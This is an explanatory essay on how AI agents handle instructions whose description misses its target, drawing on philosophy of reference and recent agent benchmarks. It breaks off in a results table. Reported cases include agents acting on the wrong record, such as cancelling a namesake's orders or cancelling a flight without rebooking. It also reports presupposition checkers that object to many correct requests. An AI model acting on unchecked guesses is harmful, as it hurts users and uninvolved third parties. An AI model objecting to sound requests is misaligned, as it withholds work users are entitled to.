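# How AI agents should act when the target an instruction describes does not exist or is the wrong thing

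## Two ways a description can miss its target

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out tasks for a user by operating other software. Users usually describe what the agent should act on ("Sarah's email", "the old launch plan", "my flight on Friday") rather than give an exact identifier. Sometimes they get the description wrong, for example because they misremember who wrote to them or mix up two meetings. Then either nothing matches the description, or it matches something the user didn't mean, and the agent has to decide what to do.

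The *description* is the part of an instruction meant to identify the thing to act on. The *intended referent* is the thing the user had in mind, and the *literal referent* is whatever the description picks out by the ordinary meaning of its words, if it picks out anything. Usually the two are the same. A *misfit* is a case in which the description fits nothing or fits something other than the intended referent. Philosophers of language have argued about such cases for decades, but for an agent the problem starts with the way software finds things.

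### From description to identifier to write

An agent affects the world through *tools*, which are functions it can call. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is.

A *lookup* searches a mailbox or opens a record without changing anything. A *write* changes something, by sending, deleting or paying. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools in much the same way. Its 42 simulated environments, which test whether agents know when to hold back, contain 541 tools: 246 lookups, 176 that change the state of the environment, and 119 read-only checks.

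Agents can both read and write in a real mailbox. Google runs a server that lets them search a user's Gmail and read, send, reply to and forward messages. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. Google's *MCP Reference* lists `search_threads` and `get_thread` for reading and `create_draft` for writing.

Software refers to messages, people and files by ID, so an agent has to find the ID that matches the user's description before it can send or change anything. In the shortest version, shown in Anthropic's post, the agent calls `search_user(name='jane')` and then `send_message(id=12345)`. For an email, the steps are roughly as follows.

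1. The agent turns the description into a query. For "Sarah's email" this might be `from:sarah`.
2. The search returns its matches. According to Google's *List Gmail messages*, each match consists of a message identifier and a thread identifier, with the newest message at the top.
3. The agent chooses a match. To see the sender, the date or the text, it has to make another call and open the message.
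4. The agent composes the reply and passes the thread's identifier along with it.

The last step no longer uses the name "Sarah". Google's *Managing Threads* lists three conditions for adding a reply to a Gmail conversation: the reply must include the thread's identifier, its reference headers must comply with the email standard, and its subject line must match. These conditions test whether the reply fits the thread, but not whether the thread is the one the user asked for, so a well-formed reply to the wrong person meets all three.

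*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) calls the resulting error an entity binding failure, in which the agent uses the correct tool but acts on something other than what the user intended. An evaluation that checks only the choice of tool and the validity of the call can score such a run as a success.

Their definition is broader than a misfit because it also covers an agent that receives a good description and picks the wrong target. In a misfit, the fault is in the instruction, so an agent can search flawlessly and still find the wrong target.

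### Sarah's email, in two inboxes

Suppose a user says, "Reply to Sarah's email and accept Thursday," but gives the wrong name. The user means an email from a colleague, Priya, who proposed meeting on Thursday.

Inbox A contains Priya's message but nothing from anyone named Sarah. "Sarah's email" is therefore an *empty description*, one that nothing in the agent's environment satisfies. A search by sender returns an empty list, which is an ordinary result for the software. The sample program in Google's guide prints "No messages found." and stops; its error handling is only for failures of the service. The agent can at least notice that the list is empty. It can also search again, for "Thursday" instead of "Sarah", and find Priya's message. It has then replaced the user's description with one of its own, and the user will not know unless the agent says so.

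Inbox B holds the same message from Priya and a three-week-old message from Sarah Lee about an invoice. Here the search returns only Sarah's message, and a reply to it goes out without an error at any step. The description literally matches this message, but it is the wrong one. Because the basic Gmail search returns only identifiers, the agent can't tell that the message is about an invoice or is three weeks old unless it opens the message.

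The difference lies in which of the instruction's *presuppositions*, the things it takes for granted, fail. "Reply to Sarah's email" presupposes that a Sarah sent one, and "Accept Thursday" presupposes that the email proposed a Thursday. In inbox A, no Sarah sent anything, and a search for the name reveals this. In inbox B, a Sarah did send an email, but it is an invoice that proposes no Thursday, so a reader finds the mismatch only by comparing it with "Accept Thursday". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse agents' errors in terms of presuppositions in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. For instance, a request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits the name.

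Whether inbox A looks empty depends on the search tool. A Gmail query filters by sender, but many search systems rank by similarity. A vector search converts the query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. According to Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, such a search always returns the number of results requested (50 by default) if the index holds that many documents, even when the query is nonsensical or the nearest documents are not very similar. Poor matches get lower similarity scores, and Microsoft offers a filter, still in preview, that removes results below a minimum score. Without a cut-off like this, an agent that searched inbox A for "Sarah's email" would receive messages from other people. Much as in inbox B, it would have a result and no error to indicate a problem.

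### Ambiguity, and targets out of reach

Misfits are easy to confuse with ambiguity, in which several things fit equally well. If two Sarahs had each proposed a Thursday, "Sarah's email" would describe both the message the user meant and another one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call a reference ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has taken the context into account. An agent can therefore often detect ambiguity by counting candidates. Counting does not help in inbox B, where exactly one message comes from a Sarah. An agent with the rule "ask whenever the search returns two or more" would write to Sarah Lee without asking. Suresh Babu and Indukuri test agents under eight conditions, which range from a clear reference through colliding names and near-duplicate records to true ambiguity, but none is a request in which the user has the name wrong.

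A lookup can also hide an ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues examine tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which one tool finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. When two customers share both, the agent sees only one, so the description looks unique and the agent has no more reason to pause than it has in inbox B.

Sometimes the user describes a target correctly but the agent cannot act on it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from missing and ambiguous referents, using instructions to robots as examples. "Give me the rubber duck" has a missing referent if there is no duck in the scene. "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" has an ambiguous one if several blocks are in view. "Put the keyboard inside the cup" identifies both objects correctly, but the keyboard does not fit. "Does the orange smell bad?"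 identifies the orange well enough, but the robot has no sense of smell. Similarly, an email agent might find Sarah's proposal but have no permission to send mail. The user would then need to grant access or send the email themselves, rather than correct the description.

A user can also identify the right thing but be mistaken about its condition. Yeke and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Turn off the monitor" when the monitor is already off. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item inside. The folder is the one the user meant, so this is not a misfit, but deleting it may do just as much damage.

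The agent cannot always tell these categories apart. Gmail's search leaves out spam and trash unless the caller includes them, and the user may have a second account that the agent cannot reach. An empty result could therefore mean that Sarah never wrote or that her message is somewhere the agent did not look.

### Three responses to the same instruction

The agent can act on its best guess at the intended target, act on the target the instruction literally describes, or ask. Asking is a form of *abstention*, which means withholding the requested action and saying so. The last column of the table lists who is harmed if the agent chooses the wrong response.

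| Response | Inbox A: no Sarah | Inbox B: Sarah Lee's invoice | Who is harmed if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the intended referent | Accepts Thursday in a reply to Priya | Accepts Thursday in a reply to Priya | The user, now committed to a meeting; Priya, who relies on it; the real Sarah, who gets no answer |
| Act on the literal referent | Has nothing to reply to and reports that | Tells Sarah Lee that Thursday is fine | Sarah Lee, who proposed nothing; Priya, who hears nothing; the user, who believes the matter settled |
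| Ask | Reports that no Sarah has written and asks whether Priya's message is the one | Asks whether the reply should go to Priya or to Sarah Lee | The user, who loses time; Priya, who waits, perhaps past Thursday |

Any agent that acts on what the user meant is acting on a guess, even if the guess is good. Here the user did have Priya's message in mind, but the agent has only the instruction and the mailbox. Suppose the user had spoken to Sarah Lee on the phone this morning and she had offered to settle the invoice on Thursday. The instruction and inbox B would be exactly the same, but replying to Priya would commit the user to a meeting they had not agreed to.

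In inbox A, responding literally is nearly the same as asking the user, because an agent that follows the exact words can only report that it found nothing. An agent that asks also offers Priya's message. In inbox B, an agent that responds literally emails someone who has nothing to do with the matter.

An agent can reduce the harm of a wrong guess by *disclosure*, which means telling the user about a doubt or a substitution while the action can still be undone. In the example, this is a reason to draft the reply rather than send it. If the agent writes "I found no email from Sarah, so this answers Priya" above the draft, the user can correct it before anyone else sees it.

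### Why agents make an old problem sharper

Secretaries and shop assistants usually cope with mistaken descriptions. A colleague, for example, probably knows who is arranging Thursday's event. Suresh Babu and Indukuri point out that an agent has to use incomplete records and whatever conversation it has seen to infer what the user considers obvious. It can also search for a recipient and send a message within seconds, often with nobody watching, so a person may never get the chance to catch the mistake.

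The same mistake does more harm when a system acts than when it only answers questions. Liu and colleagues note that the worst a question-answering system can do is give a wrong answer, while an agent's error can irreversibly alter records. In their example, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight and then found no suitable alternative. They accurately reported that the rebooking had failed, but the user no longer had a flight.

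How much a wrong target matters depends on the tool. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rank reading as low risk; drafting as medium; sending, sharing and updating as high; and deleting, cancelling and closing as critical. An agent that opens Sarah Lee's invoice by mistake wastes a moment. If it drafts a reply to her, the user may catch the mistake. If it sends the reply, Sarah receives a puzzling email. If the instruction had been to delete "Sarah's email", the agent would have deleted the invoice.

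The person affected by the mistake has often had no dealings with the agent. When Zhao and colleagues gave a retail customer a namesake with the same zip code, and the lookup returned the namesake first, agents changed the namesake's account in about a quarter of conversations, in some cases cancelling orders. The namesake was not in the conversation and had no chance to object. Ordinary access controls offer little protection against these errors. Google's mail server, for example, gives an agent the same permissions as its user, who is allowed to email Sarah Lee.

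## What the speaker means and what the words pick out

Philosophers of language argued about mistaken descriptions for most of the twentieth century, mainly about whether a statement can be true when its description fits nothing or the wrong thing. An agent needs to know what the user has ordered, which is a slightly different question. One paper in the debate discusses an order to fetch a book, but to follow its argument, a reader has to know the two theories it attacks.

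### When nothing fits

Both theories are about *definite descriptions*, phrases such as "the king of France" or "Sarah's email" that are supposed to single out one thing. Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), analysed "The F is G" as a claim that exactly one thing is F and that this thing is G. In logical notation:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

The formula does not name any particular object. If nothing is F, the whole claim is false. For example, a user who says "Sarah's email is about Thursday" says something false if no one named Sarah has sent an email.

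Peter Strawson disagreed in *On Referring* (1950). He held that a speaker who says "the F" normally refers to something and presupposes, rather than asserts, that there is an F. If there is no F, the statement is neither true nor false.

Orders are never true or false, so neither theory covers them as it stands, but Strawson's is easier to extend. On a Russellian reading, "Reply to Sarah's email" would tell the agent to make sure that exactly one email from Sarah exists and has a reply. If she hasn't sent one, the agent could start by getting her to write it. No user wants this, because the user assumes the email exists and orders only the reply.

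Strawson noticed that hearers often cope with a wrong description. His 1954 example was someone who says that "the United States Chamber of Deputies" contains representatives of two major parties. No such chamber exists, but we would probably count the speaker as having said something true. Strawson thought we amend the statement to match what we guess the speaker intended, and then judge the amended version.

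The American philosopher Keith Donnellan replied that the amendment adds nothing. Hearers could replace the wrong title with "the United States Congress" or "the lower house of Congress", and the speaker might not recognise either. In any case, they must know what the speaker had in mind before they can choose a replacement, and once they know that, they can check whether the claim is true of it. Similarly, an agent that rewrites "Sarah's email" as "Priya's email" must first have decided, on other grounds, that Priya's message is the one meant.

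### Two uses of the same words

Donnellan (1966) argued in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* that Russell and Strawson had both overlooked a difference in how people use descriptions. A speaker who uses a description *attributively* says something about whatever fits it. A speaker who uses one *referentially* wants the audience to pick out a particular person or thing, and a name or another description would have done just as well.

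His first example is "Smith's murderer is insane." Someone who finds Smith's body and has no idea who killed him might say this because the killing was so brutal, which is an attributive use. Someone who watches Jones behave strangely while on trial for the murder might say the same sentence and mean Jones, which is a referential use. If Smith in fact killed himself, the first speaker has not called anyone insane, but the second has still called Jones insane, and Jones can complain about it even though he murdered nobody.

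Questions work the same way. Someone at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the question is still about that man, and anyone who knows him can answer it. Donnellan then imagines the chairman of a teetotallers' union, who has just heard that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. He asks the same question with nobody particular in mind. If the report was wrong, his question has no straightforward answer, because it is about nobody.

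The words alone don't show which use the speaker is making. Donnellan thought this depends on the speaker's intentions on the occasion, and he warned against reducing it to what the speaker believes. Suppose everyone at the trial thinks Jones is guilty, and someone argues that anybody who killed Smith so horribly must be insane. The speaker thinks the murderer is Jones, but he is still talking about whoever did it. If someone else turns out to have done it, and that person is insane, the speaker was right. A speaker can also use a description to refer to someone without believing that it fits him. A visitor who regards the man on the throne as a usurper can do this by asking the man's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?"

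Everyday instructions to agents can resemble the trial example. A user who types "Send this to the head of legal" may believe that Dana holds the post, and may even picture her, without meaning Dana specifically. If she left last month, the user probably wants the document to go to her successor.

### "Bring me the book on the table"

Donnellan gives the example of the order "Bring me the book on the table." In one version, the speaker wants a particular book and thinks it is on the table, but it is beside the table. The listener can bring that book and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. If it is, the listener has carried out the order, even though there was no book on the table.

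In the other version, the speaker gives the same order after hearing that a book is lying on a prized antique table, where nothing should be put. If the table is bare, nobody can obey. Bringing the book from beside the table would not fulfill the order, because the speaker had no particular book in mind.

The two versions differ in what makes a book the right one. In the referential version, the speaker already had a particular book in mind and chose words to direct the listener to it. A listener who identifies that book some other way, perhaps because it is the only one in the room, has still done what the speaker wanted. In the attributive version, a book is the right one only if it is on the table. If no book is there, nothing else about the speaker's intention favors one book over another, so the listener cannot correct the description to fit a different book. The useful response is to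 report that the table is bare, which this speaker would presumably be glad to hear.

"Reply to Sarah's email and accept Thursday" resembles the referential version. The user has a particular message in mind, and Priya's message corresponds to the book beside the table.

Referential uses can also fail, but a wrong description isn't enough to make them fail. Donnellan imagines seeing a figure in the distance and asking, "Is the man carrying a walking stick the professor of history?" If the man is carrying an umbrella, the question is still about him. If the figure is a rock, the speaker has still referred to something, although a plain "no" would be misleading. The speaker fails to refer only if nothing is there, perhaps because a trick of the light looked like a man.

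Instructions about email can go wrong in each of these ways. Priya's message is like the man with the umbrella, because the agent can answer it once it realizes the name is wrong. An automatic calendar notice that the user took for a personal note would be like the rock. The agent can find the notice, but a reply accepting Thursday would reach nobody. A user might also remember an email that nobody sent, because the conversation took place in a corridor. More searching won't help then, since what the user has in mind isn't in the mailbox.

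### Kripke's reply

Donnellan concluded that a speaker can say something true with a description that fits nothing, and that neither Russell nor Strawson had described the referential use correctly. The philosopher Saul Kripke accepted Donnellan's examples but not his conclusion. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, Kripke (1977) called the literal referent the *semantic referent* and the intended referent the *speaker's referent*. By his definition, the speaker believes the two are the same.

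Kripke traced what the speaker means and what the words pick out to two kinds of intention. Speakers have a *general intention* to use an expression for a certain thing whenever they use it, such as "Sarah's email" for an email from Sarah. On a given occasion, they may also have a *specific intention* to talk about one particular thing. In Kripke's simple case, which corresponds to Donnellan's attributive use, the speaker just wants to talk about whatever fits the description. In the complex case, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and believes that it fits the description. If this belief is false, the two intentions pick out different things without the speaker noticing. The user who asks for "Sarah's email" meant to write "Sarah", because they mistakenly believed that the message they wanted to answer, which was Priya's, came from Sarah.

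The same thing happens with names. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other says, "Raking the leaves." Nobody would conclude that "Jones" has a second meaning that refers to Smith. If the difference between speaker's and semantic reference explains this exchange, it can also explain the martini drinker, and we don't need to suppose that descriptions have two meanings.

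"Her husband is kind to her" became a test case. In the version that Donnellan took from the philosopher Leonard Linsky, the woman has never married and the speaker has mistaken another man for her husband, so the description "her husband" fits no one, as in inbox A. In Kripke's version, the woman has a cruel husband and a kind lover, and the speaker mistakes the lover for the husband. The description then fits someone, but the wrong person, as in inbox B.

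Kripke then considered two replies. A listener might say, "He is kind to her, but he isn't her husband." Here "he" refers to the lover. Or the listener might say, "No, he isn't; the man you're referring to isn't her husband." Here "he" refers to the husband, even though the listener knows that the speaker meant the lover. Kripke thought this second reply hard to explain if a referential use made the words "her husband" stand for the lover, because the speaker would then not have mentioned the husband, and the listener's "he" could not refer back to him.

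Kripke's main argument was a thought experiment about a community whose language works, by stipulation, exactly as Russell said. Its members would still sometimes mistake sparkling water for champagne and say "The man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight" about a teetotaller, and their friends would still understand them. Donnellan's cases would therefore arise even in a language where Russell's theory was true, so finding them in English can't show that the theory is false of English. Kripke claimed no more than this. He suspected that Russell's theory fails for another reason, because phrases like "the table" do not contain enough information to single anything out.

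Others have looked for a position in between. *The Ambiguity Thesis vs. Kripke's defence of Russell* (Ramachandran and Rosental, 2000) discusses Marga Reimer's view that a referential utterance expresses a claim about the intended thing only if the description fits it. If the description does not fit, the speaker may still get such a claim across.

Much of this dispute makes no practical difference to an agent. Donnellan and Kripke agree that the speaker has the lover in mind and that the lover is not the husband. They disagree about what the sentence means. In inbox B, both would accept that the user had Priya's message in mind and that the words "Sarah's email" fit Sarah Lee's message.

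### Can a speaker mean anything by anything?

If the speaker's intention decides what a description refers to, a speaker may be able to use it to refer to anything. Alfred MacKay raised this objection in *Mr. Donnellan and Humpty Dumpty on Referring* (1968). In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" to mean "a nice knock-down argument" and insists that his words mean whatever he chooses. MacKay argued that Donnellan had given speakers the same freedom. In the course notes *Donnellan*, deRosset (2024) similarly reads the theory as allowing someone, in a strange enough situation, to use "the positive square root of 4" to refer to an airplane.

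Such freedom would make an agent's obedience a matter of luck. Suppose a user types "archive the March invoices" while thinking of the April ones, and nothing in the conversation or the files reveals this. If intention alone determined what the instruction meant, it would be an order to archive the April invoices, and an agent that archived the March ones would have disobeyed.

Donnellan answered in the same year, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Together Again*. He argued that what people can intend depends on what they expect to be possible, so a speaker can intend to refer to something only if hearers could be expected to recognise it from the words and the circumstances. Humpty Dumpty gave Alice no way of working out what he meant by "glory". Donnellan remarked that if he ended his article with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him, because the discussion had prepared them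 for it.

Donnellan's standard rules out Humpty Dumpty, but a speaker can meet it and still be honestly mistaken about the audience. A user may assume that an agent can see the message open on the screen, or that it remembers yesterday's conversation. If the user then types "answer her", they expect to be understood, so the intention is genuine by that standard, but the agent may have no way to recover it.

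### What the listener has to go on

JP Smit, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, gives an example in which a speaker means one person and his words pick out another. Bob says at a party, "The man over there drinking champagne is happy tonight." He is hallucinating and means Donald, who is happy but isn't there. The only man over there drinking champagne is an unhappy guest, but Bob's listeners naturally take him to mean a cheerful teetotaller across the room. Donald is therefore the speaker's referent and the unhappy guest is the semantic referent, yet the teetotaller is the person who seems relevant to the conversation.

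In *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference*, Smit calls the teetotaller the *public referent*, the object that best fits all the public evidence about whom or what the speaker means. This evidence includes the ordinary meaning of the words, what is in view, and what speaker and hearer both know. All three kinds of referent can differ. Suppose someone talks about "the richest man in the world" when Carlos Slim is slightly richer than Bill Gates, but the public evidence as a whole suggests the speaker means Gates. Slim is the semantic referent and Gates is the public referent. If the speaker privately believes Warren Buffett is the richest, and means him, Buffett is the speaker's referent.

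Smit used the Donald case against Kripke. We feel that Donnellan's party guest said something true about the man with the water, but not that Bob said something true about Donald. Kripke explained the first reaction by the speaker's referent, but then we ought to react the same way to the Donald case. Smit thinks that the reaction follows the public referent instead, although he admits that his own intuitions about the case are not definite. His better argument is that hearers have no direct access to a speaker's intention and have to rely on public evidence, so speakers who want to be understood have to make sure that the evidence shows what they mean.

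The evidence can mislead a listener even when the speaker has chosen the right words. In another of Smit's examples, the speaker really does mean the man drinking champagne, but seconds earlier a teetotaller nearby yelled with delight after a phone call. Any sensible listener will think the speaker means the teetotaller. An agent faces the same situation in inbox B if the user really does mean Sarah Lee's message because of a phone call the agent doesn't know about. Priya's message looks like the better match, so an agent that "corrects" the description will choose the wrong message.

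Smit adds that public evidence is always evidence for a particular audience. A colleague at the next desk may have overheard the phone call, while the agent has the instruction, the conversation so far and whatever it can look up. So the same words from the same user can have one public referent for the colleague and another for the agent. An agent that hasn't yet opened any messages has seen only part of the evidence available to it.

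Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, goes further and argues that hearers are never concerned with semantic reference. They want to know what the speaker means, and they use the ordinary meaning of the words as a clue, usually the main one. In Leth's version of the martini case, Jones has water in a martini glass and Smith has a real martini. The speaker says that "the man drinking martini" is drunk, and means Jones. Some hearers realise this immediately, perhaps because the speaker is gesturing at Jones. Others think of Smith until the conversation shows they were wrong, and then change their minds.

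According to Leth, semantic reference doesn't help even a quarrelsome hearer. If the hearer insists that the words really referred to Smith, the speaker can reply that this is beside the point, and can ask how anyone knows what is in the glasses without tasting it. The hearer would do better to say, "I had good reason to think you meant Smith." That is a claim about the speaker's referent, and it remains reasonable even if Smith's glass contains water.

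Leth's account suits an agent in one respect, since an agent is supposed to be a cooperative listener. If it has good evidence that the user meant Priya's message, it has no reason to prefer Sarah Lee's just because her name is Sarah. But in attributive uses the speaker wants whatever fits the description, so a hearer who cares only about the speaker's intention still has to find out what fits. Leth's hearers can also change their minds without consequence, whereas if an agent changes its mind after emailing Sarah Lee that Thursday is fine, she already has the email. The agent may have had good reason to think the user meant her message, which matters when people decide whom to blame but doesn't undo the confusion.

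### A question that separates the two uses

In *Referential and Attributive* (1979), John Searle proposed a way to tell the two uses apart. He thought that Donnellan's cases did not involve two kinds of meaning. In his view, a speaker always refers to something under some description, but often has others to fall back on. Someone who calls Jones "Smith's murderer" and then learns that Jones is innocent can fall back on "the man in the dock". For Searle, what the speaker says can still be true so long as the fallback description fits. In an attributive use the speaker has no fallback, because the description in the sentence is the one that matters.

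This suggests a practical test for instructions. Would the user still want the agent to act on the target if they knew the description didn't fit it?

Someone who asked for a reply to "Sarah's email" and learned that Priya had written it would probably say, "Oh, right, Priya's. Yes, accept." They used the name only to identify the message, and their fallback description might be "the message about meeting on Thursday" or "the one I read this morning".

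The instruction "Forward this to whoever is on call" works differently. The agent checks the rota, finds that Wen is on call tonight, and forwards the message to Wen. The user may not know who Wen is. Because the user had no particular person in mind, the description can't pick out someone other than the person they meant. It can fail only if nobody is on call. If the rota is blank for tonight, the agent is like the person looking at the bare antique table. It could send the message to last night's engineer, and that might be helpful, but it could not claim that the user meant that engineer.

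Suppose the user assumes that Tom is on call, but the rota lists Wen. Having Tom in mind does not make him the target, just as picturing Dana did not make her the target of "the head of legal". If the user learned that Tom was off duty, they would presumably want the message to go to Wen. If the instruction had been "Forward this to Tom, he's on call", it would be harder to predict what the user would want. A report of a server failure should probably go to Wen, but the user might want Tom to see a follow-up to a conversation with him whether or not he is working.

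There is a third possible answer, which Donnellan's distinction does not predict. A user says "Delete the duplicate budget file" with a particular file in mind, but that file turns out to contain figures that appear nowhere else. The agent may know which file the user meant, so the reference has succeeded. But the word "duplicate" also gave the reason for deleting the file, and that reason was mistaken. The user would want the agent to leave this file alone and, if there are no duplicates, to delete nothing. The same could happen with Priya's message, if the user was willing to give up Thursday for Sarah, the user's manager, but not for Priya.

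Searle was concerned with whether a statement can still be true. An order also depends on whether the speaker still wants the result, and a user can stop wanting it even when everyone agrees which thing they meant. So an agent has to establish that the user had something particular in mind and also consider whether the mistaken part of the description was their reason for giving the order. Only the user can say for certain, so an agent that decides for them is estimating.

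### From meaning to action

In most of these examples the listener only has to understand a remark. The main exception is Donnellan's order, where the listener brings the book from beside the table and asks whether it is the right one. The listener can put the wrong book back, but replying to the wrong email or deleting the wrong file may be harder to reverse. Donnellan explains how the listener could succeed, but not how sure the listener should be before doing something that can't be undone.

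Smit's definition has a similar limit. The public referent is whatever fits the evidence *best*, even if it fits only slightly better than the next candidate. If a listener in a conversation wrongly takes "the richest man in the world" to mean Gates, the mistake does little harm. But if an agent has equally thin evidence about which of two suppliers a user means, it would be reckless to pay one of them, even if it had correctly identified the public referent.

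Smit also holds that speakers have a duty to make their intentions evident. By that standard, the user who didn't mention the phone call with Sarah Lee is partly responsible if the agent writes to Priya. But the mistake also affects Priya, who took no part in the exchange. How much care the agent owes her depends on how much harm the mistake would do and how easily the agent could have checked. A theory of reference doesn't address either of these.

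## How an agent can find out that the description misfits

An agent can check the claims that must be true for an instruction to make sense, even though it cannot observe what the user had in mind. It lists these claims and looks up each one. The evidence may show that a claim is true, show that it is false, or leave the question open.

### Checking an instruction claim by claim

A user who says "Reply to Sarah's email and accept Thursday" assumes at least that someone named Sarah has emailed them, that only one of her emails could be the one they mean, and that she proposed a Thursday in it.

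In inbox A, a search for Sarah finds nothing, so the first claim looks false, though her message could still be in spam or trash. In inbox B, the search finds exactly one email from Sarah Lee, so the first two claims are true. To check the third, the agent has to read the email, which is an invoice with no proposal for Thursday. An agent can easily skip this check because the claim comes from the words "accept Thursday", not from the description.

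Zhao and colleagues define the three outcomes with sets. Let S contain every state the environment could be in, such as every possible content of a mailbox. The agent's *evidence*, σ, is the set of states that could have produced what the agent has observed so far. A claim φ is the set of states in which the claim holds. The claim is then

- shown true if σ ⊆ φ, so that it holds in every state the evidence allows;
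- shown false if σ ∩ φ = ∅, so that it holds in none of them;
- open if it holds in some of them and fails in others.

Before the agent searches inbox B, σ includes mailboxes with no email from a Sarah, with one, and with several. The search leaves only those with exactly one. Reading that email then rules out the mailboxes in which it proposes a Thursday.

The evidence a lookup provides depends on how the tool actually works, which the agent knows only from the tool's description. If the tool silently returns only the first match, a single result doesn't show that only one record fits, even if the agent believes it does.

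The evidence also has to concern the right record. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to refund charge C2 but reads the amount, $49.99, from charge C1. C1's amount does not establish C2's, even if the two are equal. An email agent makes the same mistake if it finds "Thursday" in Priya's message and takes this as confirmation that "Sarah's email" proposed a Thursday.

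Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 656 cases that tracks which facts an agent has established before it acts, and which record each fact is about. In 175 cases, the agent should investigate and then do nothing, and it fails if it stops before finding out why it shouldn't act. Ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it succeeded in 34% to 73% of these cases. When the same systems only had to judge a fixed proposed action, without looking anything up, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. So they could usually recognise a bad action when given the facts, but were much less reliable at collecting the facts themselves.

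### Objecting too often and too rarely

Question-answering researchers have studied how to check what a request takes for granted since at least Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978). In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), Kim, Pavlick and colleagues split the task into three steps: generate the question's presuppositions, verify them, and explain any failure to the user. They found that unverifiable presuppositions accounted for about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a standard dataset. In a preference study, people preferred answers that explained the failed presupposition to the answers existing systems gave.

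Later datasets collected more such questions. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions it took from online forums. The models tested were moderately good at finding presuppositions but struggled to judge whether those presuppositions were true, largely because the models had trouble retrieving the relevant passages. The (QA)² dataset uses real search-engine queries. *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) reports that (QA)² has 570 evaluation questions, half of which contain a false presupposition, and evaluates its own method only on that half.

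Tests that include only questions with false presuppositions can't show how often a method wrongly objects to a true one. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested detection methods on questions with true and false presuppositions and found that the methods that catch more false presuppositions also tend to "correct" more true ones. When they labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots, only about 13 contained a false presupposition. With that mix, simply answering the question gave the best overall score.

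Verification was the weak step. Wang and colleagues gave the models presuppositions about cancer that the researchers already knew to be true or false. The models rejected more than 90% of the false ones in nearly every setting, but never accepted more than 42% of the true ones. Gemini 3 Flash did better on simpler facts from Wikidata, accepting 76% of the true ones with web search.

In Zhao and colleagues' terms, these checkers treat open claims as false. Suppose an email agent did the same, catching 95% of false claims and accepting 40% of true ones. If 13 in 100 instructions rested on a false claim, the agent would catch about 12 of those but wrongly object to about 52 of the other 87, which few users would tolerate. But many of the claims an agent has to check are easier to settle than a claim about cancer. One search can show whether a Sarah has written, provided it covers the whole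 mailbox.

Language models also make the opposite mistake and go along with whatever the user assumes. Linguists call it *accommodation* when a hearer adjusts their beliefs to fit what the speaker presupposes. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* that people do this more readily when the presupposition is plausible. A hearer who didn't know the speaker had a dog would accept "I have to take my dog to the vet", but would question the same sentence about a penguin.

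Sieker and colleagues asked three models 1,104 questions in German that placed politicians at a rival party's conference, sometimes performing karaoke or a magic show. They meant the assumptions to be so blatantly false that a person would object. GPT-4o rejected them in 84% of its answers, while Llama 3 8B went along with them in half and Mistral 7B in 92%. All three models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But an instruction that mentions "Sarah's email" assumes only that the email exists, which is far more plausible than a magic show at a party conference, so a hearer has less reason to question it.

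Zhao and colleagues cite Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), who explain language models' failures to challenge harmful beliefs as accommodation. They also draw on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1979 that a hearer supplies a missing presupposition "provided that nobody objects". For an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection, and Zhao and colleagues test whether agents heed it.

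### When a search turns up a second record

The first experiment used 16 task templates in 14 domains, each with an instruction such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The agent could search for records, open them, and take one irreversible action. Its system prompt, the standing instructions from the agent's deployer, stated only its role. Zhao and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and varied whether one or two reservations matched the name, and how much of that the search results showed. With two equal matches, the agent had no basis for choosing, so they measured how often it acted anyway.

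They ran 36 earlier agents from many vendors, 80 times each in almost every condition (they did not run one agent in the condition that included a note). They also ran three of the newest models on selected conditions. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

| What the search returned | Claim that only one record fits | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
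|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | Shown true | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| The first of two matches | Open | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | Open | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | Open | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with a count of two | Shown false | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | Shown false | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

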